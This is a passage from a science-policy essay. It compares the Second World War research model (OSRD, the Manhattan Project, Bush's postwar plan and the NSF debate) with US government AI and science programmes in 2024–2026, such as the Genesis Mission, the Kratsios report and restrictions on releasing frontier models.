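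Singh also predicts that AI will have no single event like Hiroshima to force governments to act, because its harms build up gradually. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 partly contradicts this, since it was sudden and easy to trace and explain. It alarmed people in the industry, and the July statement soon followed. But it did not lead to binding federal rules, so a visible incident may be less decisive than he assumes, at least when nobody dies.

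### Withholding results in 1940 and 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Szilard would have recognised their approach, since they had told the US government first, did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

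Szilard spent 1939 trying to persuade laboratories in three countries to withhold their fission results, and one refusal was enough to defeat him. In the AI case, only two companies had to agree, as far as anyone knows. But the two had found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. Similarly, three teams measured the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other in 1939. When several groups have the same tools and are working on the same problem, withholding a result does little more than gain time.

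Delay is more useful for cryptography than it was for the bomb. The only defence against an atomic bomb was to prevent its use, so delay helped only if Germany ran out of time first. The weak cryptography can be replaced. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and both companies now plan to switch to those in the first half of 2027. Every month of secrecy gives more banks, hospitals and governments time to do the same.

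The companies also announced that the weaknesses exist, whereas Szilard wanted to hide even the fact that a chain reaction looked possible. Their announcement gives users a reason to hurry, but attackers also learn from it that there is something to find. Complete silence might not have kept attackers from learning this. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

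## What wartime research left behind

OSRD was a temporary agency that closed at the end of 1947. Anyone planning a similar agency would want to know whether five years of urgent, practical research made the United States better at inventing things afterwards or mostly used up what scientists already knew. The best numbers on this come from Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-Started*, published in its final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2023.

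### Patents, firms and jobs

Gross and Sampat traced the inventions that came out of OSRD's contracts. *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), a summary of their July 2023 draft by the think tank ITIF, puts the total at 7,900 inventions and over 3,100 patents. At the height of the war, the government helped pay for almost one in eight patented inventions.

The two economists then grouped American patents into clusters by county and technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They calculated OSRD's share of each cluster's patents in the 1940s and asked whether clusters with larger shares grew faster after the war.

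OSRD gave most of its money to places that were already good at research, so a simple comparison of patent counts would have exaggerated its effect. Gross and Sampat therefore removed each place's prewar lead and compared only the changes. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Gross said the favoured places had patented more than others before the war, but the gap had not been widening.

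Middlesex County, where MIT ran the Rad Lab, is their standard example. Patenting there was steady for about ten years before the war, roughly doubled during and near the end of it, and fell back to the old level just afterwards. It then began a long climb, while patenting in other Massachusetts counties stayed fairly flat. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary of the first draft, reports the same pattern across the clusters that OSRD backed most heavily.

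ITIF gives these estimates for a cluster where OSRD's share was twice as large as elsewhere:

- about 30 percent more patents by 1970;
- more than twice as many new high-tech manufacturing firms by the 1970s;
- more than twice as many high-tech manufacturing jobs in 1980.

OSRD funding increased local electronics patenting at least into the 1970s. If OSRD funded 5 percent of one county's wartime electronics patents and 10 percent of a similar county's, the second county would have earned about 130 electronics patents in 1970 for every 100 earned by the first.

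The figure for jobs is the least reliable. According to NBER, the 2020 draft linked a doubling of OSRD patents to only 60 to 65 percent higher employment in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s. The two drafts used different measures, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on both.

The wartime inventions cannot explain the later growth by themselves, because patenting fell back before taking off. Gross and Sampat point instead to agglomeration, in which firms and researchers benefit from being near each other, so a place with a head start keeps attracting more of them. They also note that some wartime laboratories still operate, including Caltech's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which grew out of the rocket programme, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which grew out of the proximity fuze programme.

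All of this shows OSRD's effect only if the favoured clusters would otherwise have grown no faster than the rest. The steady prewar trends support that assumption but cannot prove it. OSRD looked for the most capable researchers, who might have done unusually well in the postwar electronics boom even without its help. Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020) reports that Gross and Sampat could not account for how much OSRD had built on the existing scientific knowledge of regions and institutions.

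Cold War funding is another complication. By 1949–50 the federal government was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development, nearly twice OSRD's entire wartime total. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear work from the Army, accounted for 90 percent of that spending, according to *NSF and Postwar US Science* (Blevins, 2025). If much of this money went to the places OSRD had favoured, their growth reflects decades of further funding as well as the war, and a government that funded a five-year programme and then stopped should not expect the same result.

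Comparing counties also cannot show that the country as a whole gained, because places such as Cambridge may have gained physicists whom other places lost. Comparing the United States with Britain and France helps address this problem. By 1970, American patenting in OSRD's main technologies was more than 50 percent higher than theirs, relative to prewar levels. The occupation of France and Britain's near-bankruptcy could explain part of that gap if they held back those technologies more than others.

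The published abstract describes wartime research as "creating technology clusters". NBER's more cautious summary says the growth seemed to occur mainly in counties that already patented heavily in the same technologies. That version is the safer guide for a government that hopes to start a new industry where none exists. Sampat concludes that applied research on specific problems can have lasting economic effects, but that it can also widen the gap between regions, which Senator Kilgore had complained about during the war.

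### Bush's plan for peacetime

In a letter of November 1944, Roosevelt asked Bush how to publish wartime discoveries, continue the medical work, support research and train young scientists. Bush said the letter came out of a conversation in which he told the president he was worried about science after the war. Mills and Mills (2020), in *The Science Before the War*, say more bluntly that Bush suggested the idea to Roosevelt specifically to counter Kilgore, who was already promoting a plan of his own.

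Roosevelt had requested the report but died in April 1945, so Bush (1945) addressed *Science—the Endless Frontier* to Truman. Four committees had advised Bush. The medical committee consulted about 350 people, including representatives of 73 of the country's 77 medical schools.

Bush's main argument concerned basic research, which he defined as research "performed without thought of practical ends" and which produced what he called "scientific capital". He argued that companies would not pay for enough basic research because it rarely leads straight to a product, and that Americans could no longer rely on discoveries from a Europe ravaged by war. He also thought that applied work was outgrowing the science it drew on. Between 1930 and 1940, research spending by industry and government rose from $140 million to $309 million, while spending by universities and research institutes rose only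 from about $25 million to $35.5 million.

He recommended a National Research Foundation with these features:

- The president would appoint about nine unpaid, part-time members, and they would choose the director.
- The foundation would fund outside institutions and run no laboratories. The institutions would control their own staff, methods and research.
- It could commit money for five years or longer.
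- It would cover medicine, the natural sciences and long-range military research, and also pay for scholarships and publications.

Bush expected the research programme to cost about $10 million at first and perhaps $50 million a year after five years. One of his committees also proposed 24,000 undergraduate scholarships and 900 graduate fellowships, costing about $30 million a year. Recipients would join a reserve of scientists whom the government could call up in an emergency.

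Roosevelt had written that he saw no reason why the lessons of OSRD could not be used in peacetime. Bush agreed about many of them but wanted the country to "proceed with caution in carrying over the methods which work in wartime". He gave several reasons:

- Government agencies had put scientists to work on fairly narrow projects, whereas he thought broad progress came from people following their own curiosity.
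- Secrecy had kept research groups from learning what others were doing. Bush accepted this only as an emergency measure.
- Scientists had largely stopped looking for answers to fundamental problems. "We have been living on our fat," he wrote.
- Basic research takes a long time, and he said that it "ceases to be basic" when the people paying for it expect immediate results.

Yet Bush wanted to keep much of OSRD's administration. The foundation would place contracts without competitive bidding, repay actual costs with no profit, and ask for less detailed accounts than other agencies did. He also thought government could still speed up a new drug's development after its discovery, as it had with penicillin. He was warning mainly against secrecy and official control of research, and much less against OSRD's way of paying for it. Shortly after the war he called OSRD a "richly suggestive guide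 for other undertakings", although Gross and Sampat point out that his 1945 report did not recommend its approach for other problems.

### Kilgore, Truman and the National Science Foundation

The government released Bush's report on 19 July 1945, according to NSF's *75 years on the endless frontier*. The same day, Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a bill that OSRD staff had drafted based on the report. Nobody had consulted Kilgore. Blevins writes that he reportedly felt "double-crossed" and introduced his own bill the following Monday.

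Kilgore had been working on the question since 1942. His first two bills, neither of which got out of committee, would have created a federal office to fund and conduct research and to coordinate both private and public science. In a twelve-page letter about the 1943 bill, Bush objected that it promoted science for military preparedness and neglected science's main purpose of increasing human understanding. The objection is surprising from the man in charge of weapons research, but it fits his view that wartime science was an exception.

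AEI's *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past* sets out the main differences between Bush and Kilgore. It describes Kilgore as wanting applied research, although his plans also covered basic research.

| | Bush | Kilgore | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the director | The foundation's members | The president | The president |
| Main kind of research | Basic | Applied, with some basic | Basic, with more engineering and applied work later |
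| How to distribute money | By merit | Partly by region | By merit, with a programme for neglected states from 1979 |
| Social sciences | Left out | Included | A small programme at first; Congress added them explicitly in 1968 |

Bush and Kilgore also disagreed about patents. Bush thought the government would normally need only a free licence for its own purposes, which was close to the OSRD terms that Kilgore had criticised.

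The hardest question was who would be in charge. Bush told Bernard Baruch that the issue was whether the government would only support science or also control it. A historian quoted in JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* says Kilgore's allies saw presidential control as a way for voters to influence the goals of research. Bush denied that he wanted to escape accountability, and his report made the foundation responsible to the president and Congress, but that is hard to reconcile with a director the president could not choose.

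Truman saw the same problem. In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's design, by 79 votes to 8 in the Senate, but Truman refused to sign it. The foundation would have had 24 part-time members who needed to meet only once a year. They would have elected a part-time executive committee of nine, which would normally have appointed the director. Truman wrote in his veto message (Truman Library, 1947) that the plan showed "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes". He also pointed out that most members would work for institutions eligible for the foundation's grants.

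OSRD had much the same conflict of interest, since its three largest contractors all had someone on Bush's original committee. Roosevelt accepted this in an emergency, and he had at least appointed Bush himself. Truman had less reason to accept it in a permanent foundation. The veto also had little immediate cost, because Congress had given the foundation no new money, only the possibility of transfers from other agencies.

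On 10 May 1950, Truman signed a compromise bill that created the National Science Foundation (NSF). The president appoints its director, who shares decisions with a 24-member board. Its first budget was $225,000, less than a fortieth of what Bush had suggested for research alone in the first year.

By then other agencies were already funding most areas of research. The National Institutes of Health had become the main funder of medical research, the Office of Naval Research supported university science, and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for nuclear physics. The Bureau of the Budget wanted the NSF to evaluate this work and remove duplication. The NSF's first director, Alan Waterman, who had worked for Bush's NDRC, declined because he thought a tiny new agency had no authority over larger ones. The NSF became a substantial funder only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial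 satellite, in 1957. Congress then nearly tripled its budget, to $133 million for 1959.

### Did Bush's own methods defeat his plan?

Bush was disappointed by how far the military's research grew and how little control civilians had over it. Larry Owens, in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, traces both problems to the methods that let Bush mobilise so quickly. Bush's generation had learned in the 1920s to have private organisations carry out public tasks in partnership with government, and OSRD's contracts followed the same approach. The contracts brought good laboratories into the war at once, but Owens argues that they also encouraged such partnerships to multiply with nobody in control.

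During the war, every OSRD contract needed Bush's approval, so one civilian could see the whole programme. But research contracts don't require such a person. Once MIT had learned to work under contract for OSRD, the Navy could offer it similar terms directly. Civilian agencies, meanwhile, largely gave up contracts. The National Institutes of Health and later the NSF mostly used grants, which researchers preferred because they could choose their own problems and change direction freely.

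The five-year delay is a rival explanation. In *Connected Horizons*, Gil (2024), writing as chair of the NSF's board, describes how the Navy and the National Institutes of Health built up their programmes while Congress argued. According to Mills and Mills, the Office of Naval Research promised to transfer its basic research to the new foundation, then broke that promise. If Congress had acted in 1945, Bush's agency might have established its programmes first.

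That seems plausible for medicine and ordinary university science, but less convincing for weapons. With the Cold War beginning, the armed services would probably have kept control of most military research whatever Congress had done. Bush was also partly responsible for the delay. Truman vetoed the 1947 bill because it would have let private citizens run a public agency, the same habit Owens criticises.

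Owens is probably right about how the system spread, but this does not mean that Bush should have avoided contracts. The obvious alternative in 1940 was to expand the Army's and Navy's own laboratories, over which civilians would have had even less say. A more practical criticism is that nobody had settled who would supervise the contractors after OSRD closed.

### Did the war use up the country's science?

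Mills and Mills make a different criticism, aimed at people who cite the war as proof that governments should direct research towards practical goals. They trace three wartime technologies back to work that nobody had directed:

- **The bomb:** In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles jiggling in water. Einstein's explanation of this in 1905 helped to establish that atoms exist, and nuclear physics followed.
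- **The computer:** George Boole published an algebra of logic in 1847. Ninety years later Claude Shannon, a student who looked after Bush's calculating machine at MIT, showed that it could describe electrical switches.
- **Radar:** James Clerk Maxwell's equations of 1864 implied radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz later produced in his laboratory.

Even directed research could succeed by accident. In 1935 the British Air Ministry offered £1,000 for a "death ray" that could kill a sheep at a hundred yards. Arnold Wilkins calculated that it would need far too much power, but he had heard postal workers complain that passing aircraft disturbed their radio signals, and he suggested using radio to detect aircraft instead.

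Mills and Mills conclude from such cases that governments need to fund curiosity-driven research as well as practical projects. Bush had gone further in 1945. He believed that wartime scientists had drawn on a large stock of earlier discoveries and added little to it, so an urgent programme uses up existing knowledge without replacing it.

Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, calls Bush's claim that free inquiry produces technology a "beautiful lie" and credits digital computing and nuclear power to scientists working on the needs of the Defense Department. The history only partly supports him, since Hahn and Strassmann were not trying to build a reactor when they split uranium. But Mills and Mills work backwards from famous successes, which will always turn up some distant precursor in research done out of curiosity. Their method cannot show how much undirected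 research produced nothing useful, or whether more of it would have been a better use of money.

They also overstate what the government spent on radar research. They say it spent $1.5 billion developing radar at MIT, but that is about fourteen times what MIT received from OSRD for all purposes, and closer to what the military paid for finished equipment. Research was therefore a fairly small part of the total cost of radar.

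Gross and Sampat's results are the best evidence against Bush's fear. The fields where OSRD spent most grew faster after the war, when they should have slowed down if the war had mainly exhausted American science. Gross also says that several of these fields, such as microwave radar, had little existing capacity to draw on. Mills and Mills themselves credit radar research with helping to produce the transistor.

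Still, patents count inventions, not discoveries, so they cannot show whether scientists replaced the basic knowledge they had drawn on. "Spending" that knowledge is also a slightly misleading description, since engineers did not use up Maxwell's equations by building radar sets. The supply of unapplied discoveries can run short, but if these take ninety years to become useful, as Boole's did, a five-year pause in basic research may do little visible harm.

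Bush had firmer evidence of a shortage of scientifically trained people. The armed forces had taken nearly all physically fit graduate students who were not doing war research, and he believed no ally or enemy had cut scientific education so drastically. He estimated that about 150,000 students had missed bachelor's degrees in science and technology because of the war, and that by 1955 the country would be short of about 17,000 people with advanced degrees. Some of these students could return to college as veterans, but training a scientist to doctoral level took at least six years.

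## US government AI programmes that invoke the wartime model

After the war, Bush worried about the harm its methods had done to American science. Officials who cite the war in AI policy mostly cite its successes, as they did on at least five prominent occasions between November 2024 and July 2026.

| Date | What officials proposed | Who would pay | Who would direct it | Position in December 2026 |
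|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI | Congress, with no sum named | The executive branch, through contracts with companies | Apparently not adopted |
| February 2025 | "Manhattan Project 2" | Not stated | The Energy Department | A slogan, with no programme of that name |
| March 2025 | A successor to Bush's 1945 report | No spending attached | Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser | Delivered in July 2026 |
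| November 2025 | The Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research | Several federal agencies, with company partners | The Energy Department | 297 projects selected |
| July 2026 | New research priorities for the 2028 budget | Agencies, from money Congress has yet to vote | The White House sets priorities and agencies choose projects | Guidance for budget requests |

### A race to AGI

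The earliest proposal, for an AGI programme, is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. All twelve members approved the report, which lists the programme first among its ten key recommendations.

The commission suggested letting the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and funding them. It also suggested a "DX rating" for the things AI companies need. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a supplier has to fill rated orders before ordinary ones, and DX orders before all others. A factory with one electrical transformer to spare would have to send it to the AGI project even if another customer had ordered it first.

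Both steps have wartime precedents. OSRD worked through contracts, and Groves won the right to use the top wartime priority rating within days of taking command of the Manhattan Project. But Bush's contracts paid for research that companies and universities mostly would not have done otherwise, whereas the companies the commission wanted to fund were already trying to build AGI with private money. Public money might still have sped them up, which was the commission's aim. The commission gave no specific funding plan (Digital Watch, *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*), so it is impossible to judge by how much.

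The goal was also less clearly defined than building a bomb. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fall well short of the second. Neither of the two steps concerns how to control such a system once it exists.

A year later the same commission asked Congress for a major national initiative on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). This suggests that the commission invoked the Manhattan Project more to convey its ambition than to propose a worked-out design for AI.

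### "Manhattan Project 2"

On 28 February 2025, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where the Army had enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2" (WPLN, *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*). He thought it just as important that the United States win this time.

Wright's most practical point was that his department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. The wartime parallel is reasonable here, since the Army chose Oak Ridge partly for the Tennessee Valley Authority's power supply. The same authority now plans to build a small reactor nearby, and Wright visited the site on the same trip.

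Energy Secretary Chris Wright also visited a day-long event at which scientists from nine national laboratories tried out AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes the scientists as testing the models and helping to improve future ones. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) puts attendance at more than 1,000. The event was useful, but it had little in common with the Manhattan Project beyond the location. In 1943 the government owned the technology and companies such as DuPont worked for it, whereas the scientists at this event were trying out technology that belonged to companies.

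### A letter modelled on Roosevelt's

On 26 March 2025 President Trump wrote to Kratsios, the new director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. "Just as FDR tasked Vannevar Bush," he wrote, he was asking Kratsios three questions: how to keep the United States ahead in technologies such as AI, how to revive American research, and how to make sure that all Americans benefit. The letter appears at the front of Kratsios's reply, *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026).

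Trump's letter to Kratsios openly imitates Roosevelt's letter to Bush, but the two presidents wanted nearly opposite things. Roosevelt asked how to turn a wartime organisation to peaceful uses, while Trump wanted the country to "recapture the urgency" of the last century in peacetime. Bush was running a large research agency and could draw on its experience and staff, whereas Kratsios heads an advisory office and depends on other agencies to carry out his ideas. Kratsios took almost sixteen months to reply, about twice as long as Bush.

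### The Genesis Mission

Genesis is the most substantial of the five. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, AI systems, scientific instruments and data into one platform. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

Genesis is a programme to use AI in science, and AGI is not its goal. In their guidance for the 2028 budget, Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, say it should avoid crowding into fields of AI research that already have plenty of private money. It is therefore not the commission's race to AGI, though the Energy Department makes the two easy to confuse by now calling the work "Super Intelligence (SI) for science".

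According to Kratsios, the department is supposed to choose the problems best suited to today's AI systems, which have a huge number of possible answers, a lot of well-organised data and a clear way to score progress. Predicting the shapes of proteins was ideal on all three counts. The order calls for at least 20 such challenges, in fields including nuclear fusion, critical materials and semiconductors, with a review every year.

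Some projects will also connect AI to robotic laboratories, where the AI chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result helps the AI choose the next one. Kratsios writes that a new material can take about 20 years to go from the laboratory into use, and that this approach might cut the time to a tenth. That seems optimistic for anything that also needs safety tests or a new factory, since he acknowledges elsewhere that AI cannot speed those up very much.

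By late 2026 the programme had given out real money:

- In July the government put the mission at $5 billion, with several agencies contributing, according to Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) announced nearly 300 projects, after applications from all 50 states.
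- In October the department added 12 larger "Phase II" projects and 6 smaller ones, for a first-year total of 297, as the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) relates.
- The new Phase II awards came to $159 million. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, also lists $96 million for early-career researchers and a graduate fellowship.

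The new Phase II awards average about $13 million, compared with roughly $3.6 million in 2022 dollars for the average OSRD contract. The programme as a whole, however, is much smaller relative to its field. Kratsios reports that American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025, over eighty times the programme's $5 billion.

It is also unclear how much of the $5 billion is new. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis and previously chaired the NSF's board, has spent months asking Congress for more money, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). He denies reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026)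 credits the mission with "billions in public-private partnerships", without separating federal money from companies' money. Bush avoided this kind of dispute in his first year because Roosevelt could fund the NDRC with money he already controlled.

Genesis borrows some methods from the wartime effort. The government chooses the problems, and outside researchers apply to work on them, much as they did for the Committee on Medical Research. But Genesis relies heavily on the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which employ about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff and receive about $20 billion a year. Bush preferred to leave researchers in their own universities and companies. In this respect Genesis draws more on Groves's model than on Bush's, since several of the laboratories, including Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, began as parts of the Manhattan Project.

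Genesis aims to double scientific productivity in ten years, which means increasing it by about 7 percent a year, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Counts of papers and citations are the obvious choice, but Kratsios himself expects AI to make them easy to game. The government may therefore have trouble showing in 2035 whether Genesis has worked.

### New priorities for research

Kratsios delivered his report on 21 July 2026, along with the budget guidance he had written with Vought. They ask agencies to move money towards basic research, especially in the physical sciences and engineering, and to support six national missions. One is Genesis, and the others cover quantum computing, fusion power, space, robotics and semiconductors.

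Several of their proposals for funding research have precedents in Bush's work, whether or not they had these in mind:

- **Fast grants:** Researchers would apply in a few pages and hear back in under a month. The NDRC could approve a contract in less than a week.
- **Long grants:** The best researchers would get five years or more, with all the money set aside at the start. Bush wanted commitments of this length in peacetime, though his wartime contracts often ran for six months.
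- **"Golden tickets":** One reviewer could recommend an unusual proposal that a panel might reject. The NDRC's section members had similar freedom to back people they trusted.
- **Service requirements:** Agencies would consider asking holders of fellowships to serve the country afterwards, in a job that could be anything from teaching to starting a company. Bush's advisers had wanted scholarship holders to join a reserve that the government could call up.

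Kratsios departs from Bush on indirect costs. He wants to limit these payments, which he says average more than 40 percent at NIH-funded institutions, while the same institutions often accept 10 to 15 percent from private funders. OSRD paid a third of direct costs in the earlier example, so Kratsios could trim today's rates somewhat without paying less than Bush did. Cutting them to what private funders pay would put them well below OSRD's rate.

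None of this has funding yet. The 2028 fiscal year starts in October 2027, and Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to work within their existing budget limits. Bush's 1945 report, by contrast, estimated what its proposals would cost.

### The case for a new compact

Kratsios agrees with Bush that government has to pay for research with slow or widely shared benefits, because investors will not. But he complains that agencies still work as if it were 1950. American companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education together. The federal share of basic research funding has fallen from over 70 percent in the 1960s to 40 percent.

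AI is Kratsios's clearest example. The companies that train the most capable models own supercomputers worth tens of billions of dollars and can outbid any university for staff. University researchers still do important work on new algorithms, including some that companies have little reason to pursue, but they need the companies' machines to test it at full scale. Kratsios therefore wants partnerships that give researchers access to those machines. He says the government should "shape the arena rather than direct discovery".

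He also wants the government to care more about what happens after a discovery. He writes that Americans invented the flat-panel display but Asian manufacturers captured the market. In his view, the US government paid for research and trusted that national strength would follow, while China planned research and industry together.

SCSP reaches a similar conclusion from outside the government. It gives three reasons why Bush's division of labour between government, universities and industry no longer works: industry controls the frontier tools, AI is changing how scientists make discoveries, and the United States has a peer competitor. The essay is the third in a series about old institutions that need new missions. In the second, SCSP proposed making the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly Lyman Briggs's National Bureau of Standards, the country's hub for measuring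 AI systems and setting standards for them.

The argument about tools is strong for AI but weaker for science in general. A chemist may need a company's AI model, but the government owns the particle accelerators and synchrotrons that Kratsios wants to open to business, so companies in those fields ask the government for access.

### Donovan's reply

Responding in November 2026 to an interview in which Kratsios had made much the same case, Cole Donovan argues in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* that the system Kratsios wants to replace never really existed. When federal research spending peaked in the late 1960s, most of it went to developing things such as rockets. The government's own laboratories now spend 74 percent of their money on development, 16 percent on applied research and less than 10 percent on basic research. Other agencies have long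 done research that nobody meant to commercialise, such as making maps or standardising fire hydrants.

This is good history, but it weakens Kratsios's argument less than Donovan suggests. Kratsios, too, calls the old model a simplification "even then". The figures for government laboratories are also weak evidence about grants to universities, which Kratsios mainly wants to change.

Donovan's second argument is more awkward for the White House. Kratsios believes that science is slowing down and that business should play a larger part. Donovan doubts the slowdown but argues that, if it is real, it happened while business was already taking a larger part. Private sources provide three-quarters of research and development spending, and businesses fund a third of basic research, up from 19 percent in 2000.

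Kratsios could reply that most business money still goes into late-stage products, so business spending is weak evidence of why breakthroughs are rarer. His main example is medicine, where federal funding grew a great deal but new drug approvals did not. Neither man has shown what caused the slowdown, or that there is one. But Donovan is surely right that companies pay mostly for research close to their business. He cites research on the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, which led unexpectedly to treatments for obesity. AI companies have strong reasons to improve AI but much less reason to fund research of that kind.

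### Building up and cutting back

Federal science was losing people and grants while the White House was planning a golden age. Rogers (2026) reports in *America's compact between science and politics is broken* that nearly 95,000 scientists have left federal employment. This is more than twice the technical staff of all the national laboratories on which Genesis depends. The NSF and the NIH were making about three-quarters of their usual number of awards, and perhaps 2,600 grants worth $1.4 billion were still frozen or in doubt in June 2026.

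According to Rogers, the NIH used to publish as many as 850 calls for particular kinds of research each year, but it published 120 in 2025 and only 14 by mid-March 2026. Kratsios says the NIH now needs fewer formal calls because it lists its priorities on a website, which would explain at least part of the fall. The drop in awards is therefore better evidence of a cut.

In 2024, NASA gave the designers of an X-ray telescope called AXIS $5 million to refine their plan. Nearly 4,000 NASA employees, about a fifth of the workforce, then took buyouts or early retirement within a few weeks. AXIS lost 20 people, including the inventor of its mirrors. Managers moved other engineers to projects in the president's proposed budget before Congress had voted on it. The remaining team missed its cost target, and NASA dropped the telescope.

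The administration can fairly reply that it has proposed the largest research budget in American history. Donovan accepts this but adds that most of the money would go to the Defense Department. More funding for weapons development does not help astronomers who have lost their teams.

Bush mobilised science in 1940 by adding to what existed, whereas the government is now starting a national effort in AI for science while shrinking some of the agencies that would supply the scientists and data. AI might make up for some lost staff, but it could not have replaced the AXIS engineers in 2025, and relying on it to replace their successors would be a considerable risk.

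### Holding models back

In June 2026 the government also began to restrict frontier models. Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give officials access to their top models up to 30 days before release, but he disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, covers these events.

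That verdict seems right. A government mobilises an industry by paying it or ordering it to work on a public problem. Here the companies chose what to build and paid for it themselves, and officials influenced only whether and when they could release it, which is regulation, whatever the White House calls it. Officials could also use the month of early access to prepare the country's defences against what a new model can do. That would serve mobilisation, but as a by-product of a check on private products.

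The closest wartime parallel to the voluntary part is Gregory Breit's committee for vetting physics papers, which also depended on cooperation. But its members were scientists judging other scientists' work, and a journal that ignored it faced no obvious penalty. By contrast, every AI company knew after 12 June what the government could do if it objected to a model.

Compulsion also fits poorly with the July report. Three weeks after Anthropic's models came back, Kratsios praised the American freedom to experiment "without asking leave at every step". He conceded that prudence is wise before a technology goes into wide use, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but a company would have trouble working out from them when it needs permission.

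In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not release details of the framework. Published rules would help, because an AI company cannot negotiate over a standard it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are testing for real dangers or favouring some companies over others. Bush's contractors were better placed, since they could read the NDRC's patent clause and bargain over it.

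## Which parts of the wartime model fit AI

People who ask for a "Manhattan Project" for AI want different things. Poneman (2024), a former deputy energy secretary, notes in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that some want the government to advance the technology and others want it to build guardrails. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, wants a Manhattan Project-scale response to AI's dangers. The congressional commission of 2024 wanted to reach AGI first. Wartime methods may suit some of these aims but not others.

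### Why the bomb is a poor model for most problems

AI is only the latest subject of such calls. LSE's *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023) mentions earlier ones for COVID-19 vaccines, climate change and cancer. David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin, who study innovation policy, made an influential argument against this habit in a 2010 article, *Technology policy and global warming*. As Gross and Sampat summarise it, climate research differs from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme in four main ways:

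- The bomb and the moon landing were specific technological goals with one customer, the government. Climate research has to serve countless users around the world, each with different needs.
- Those users already own power plants, vehicles and factories that work, so they have a reason to put off replacing them.
- Private companies will have to put many of the results into use.
- Many governments and organisations already do the research, and nobody is in a position to set common priorities for them.

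A new battery does nothing for the climate until millions of people buy it, whereas the Army had only to satisfy itself.

Gross and Sampat largely agree, but they think critics and admirers of the wartime model are both looking at the wrong part of it. OSRD pursued many goals at once for many military users, which makes it a better match for broad problems. Their comparison looks like this:

| | Manhattan Project and Apollo | OSRD | Climate change | COVID-19 |
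|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one specific technological solution? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who are the customers? | Concentrated | Diffuse, but within the military | Diffuse | Diffuse |
| Is coordination with other agencies and countries valuable? | Not much | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must users change how they work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do private companies play a large part in deployment? | No | No | Yes | In some areas |
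| How much existing equipment needs replacing? | Little | Little | A lot | Little |

The entry on coordination with other countries looks doubtful, since such coordination mattered a good deal to the bomb. A British report persuaded Bush that it was feasible. Calling OSRD's customers "diffuse" also overstates how spread out they were, because all the American services answered to the same president. An agency that has to reach hospitals and households has a harder job than Bush did.

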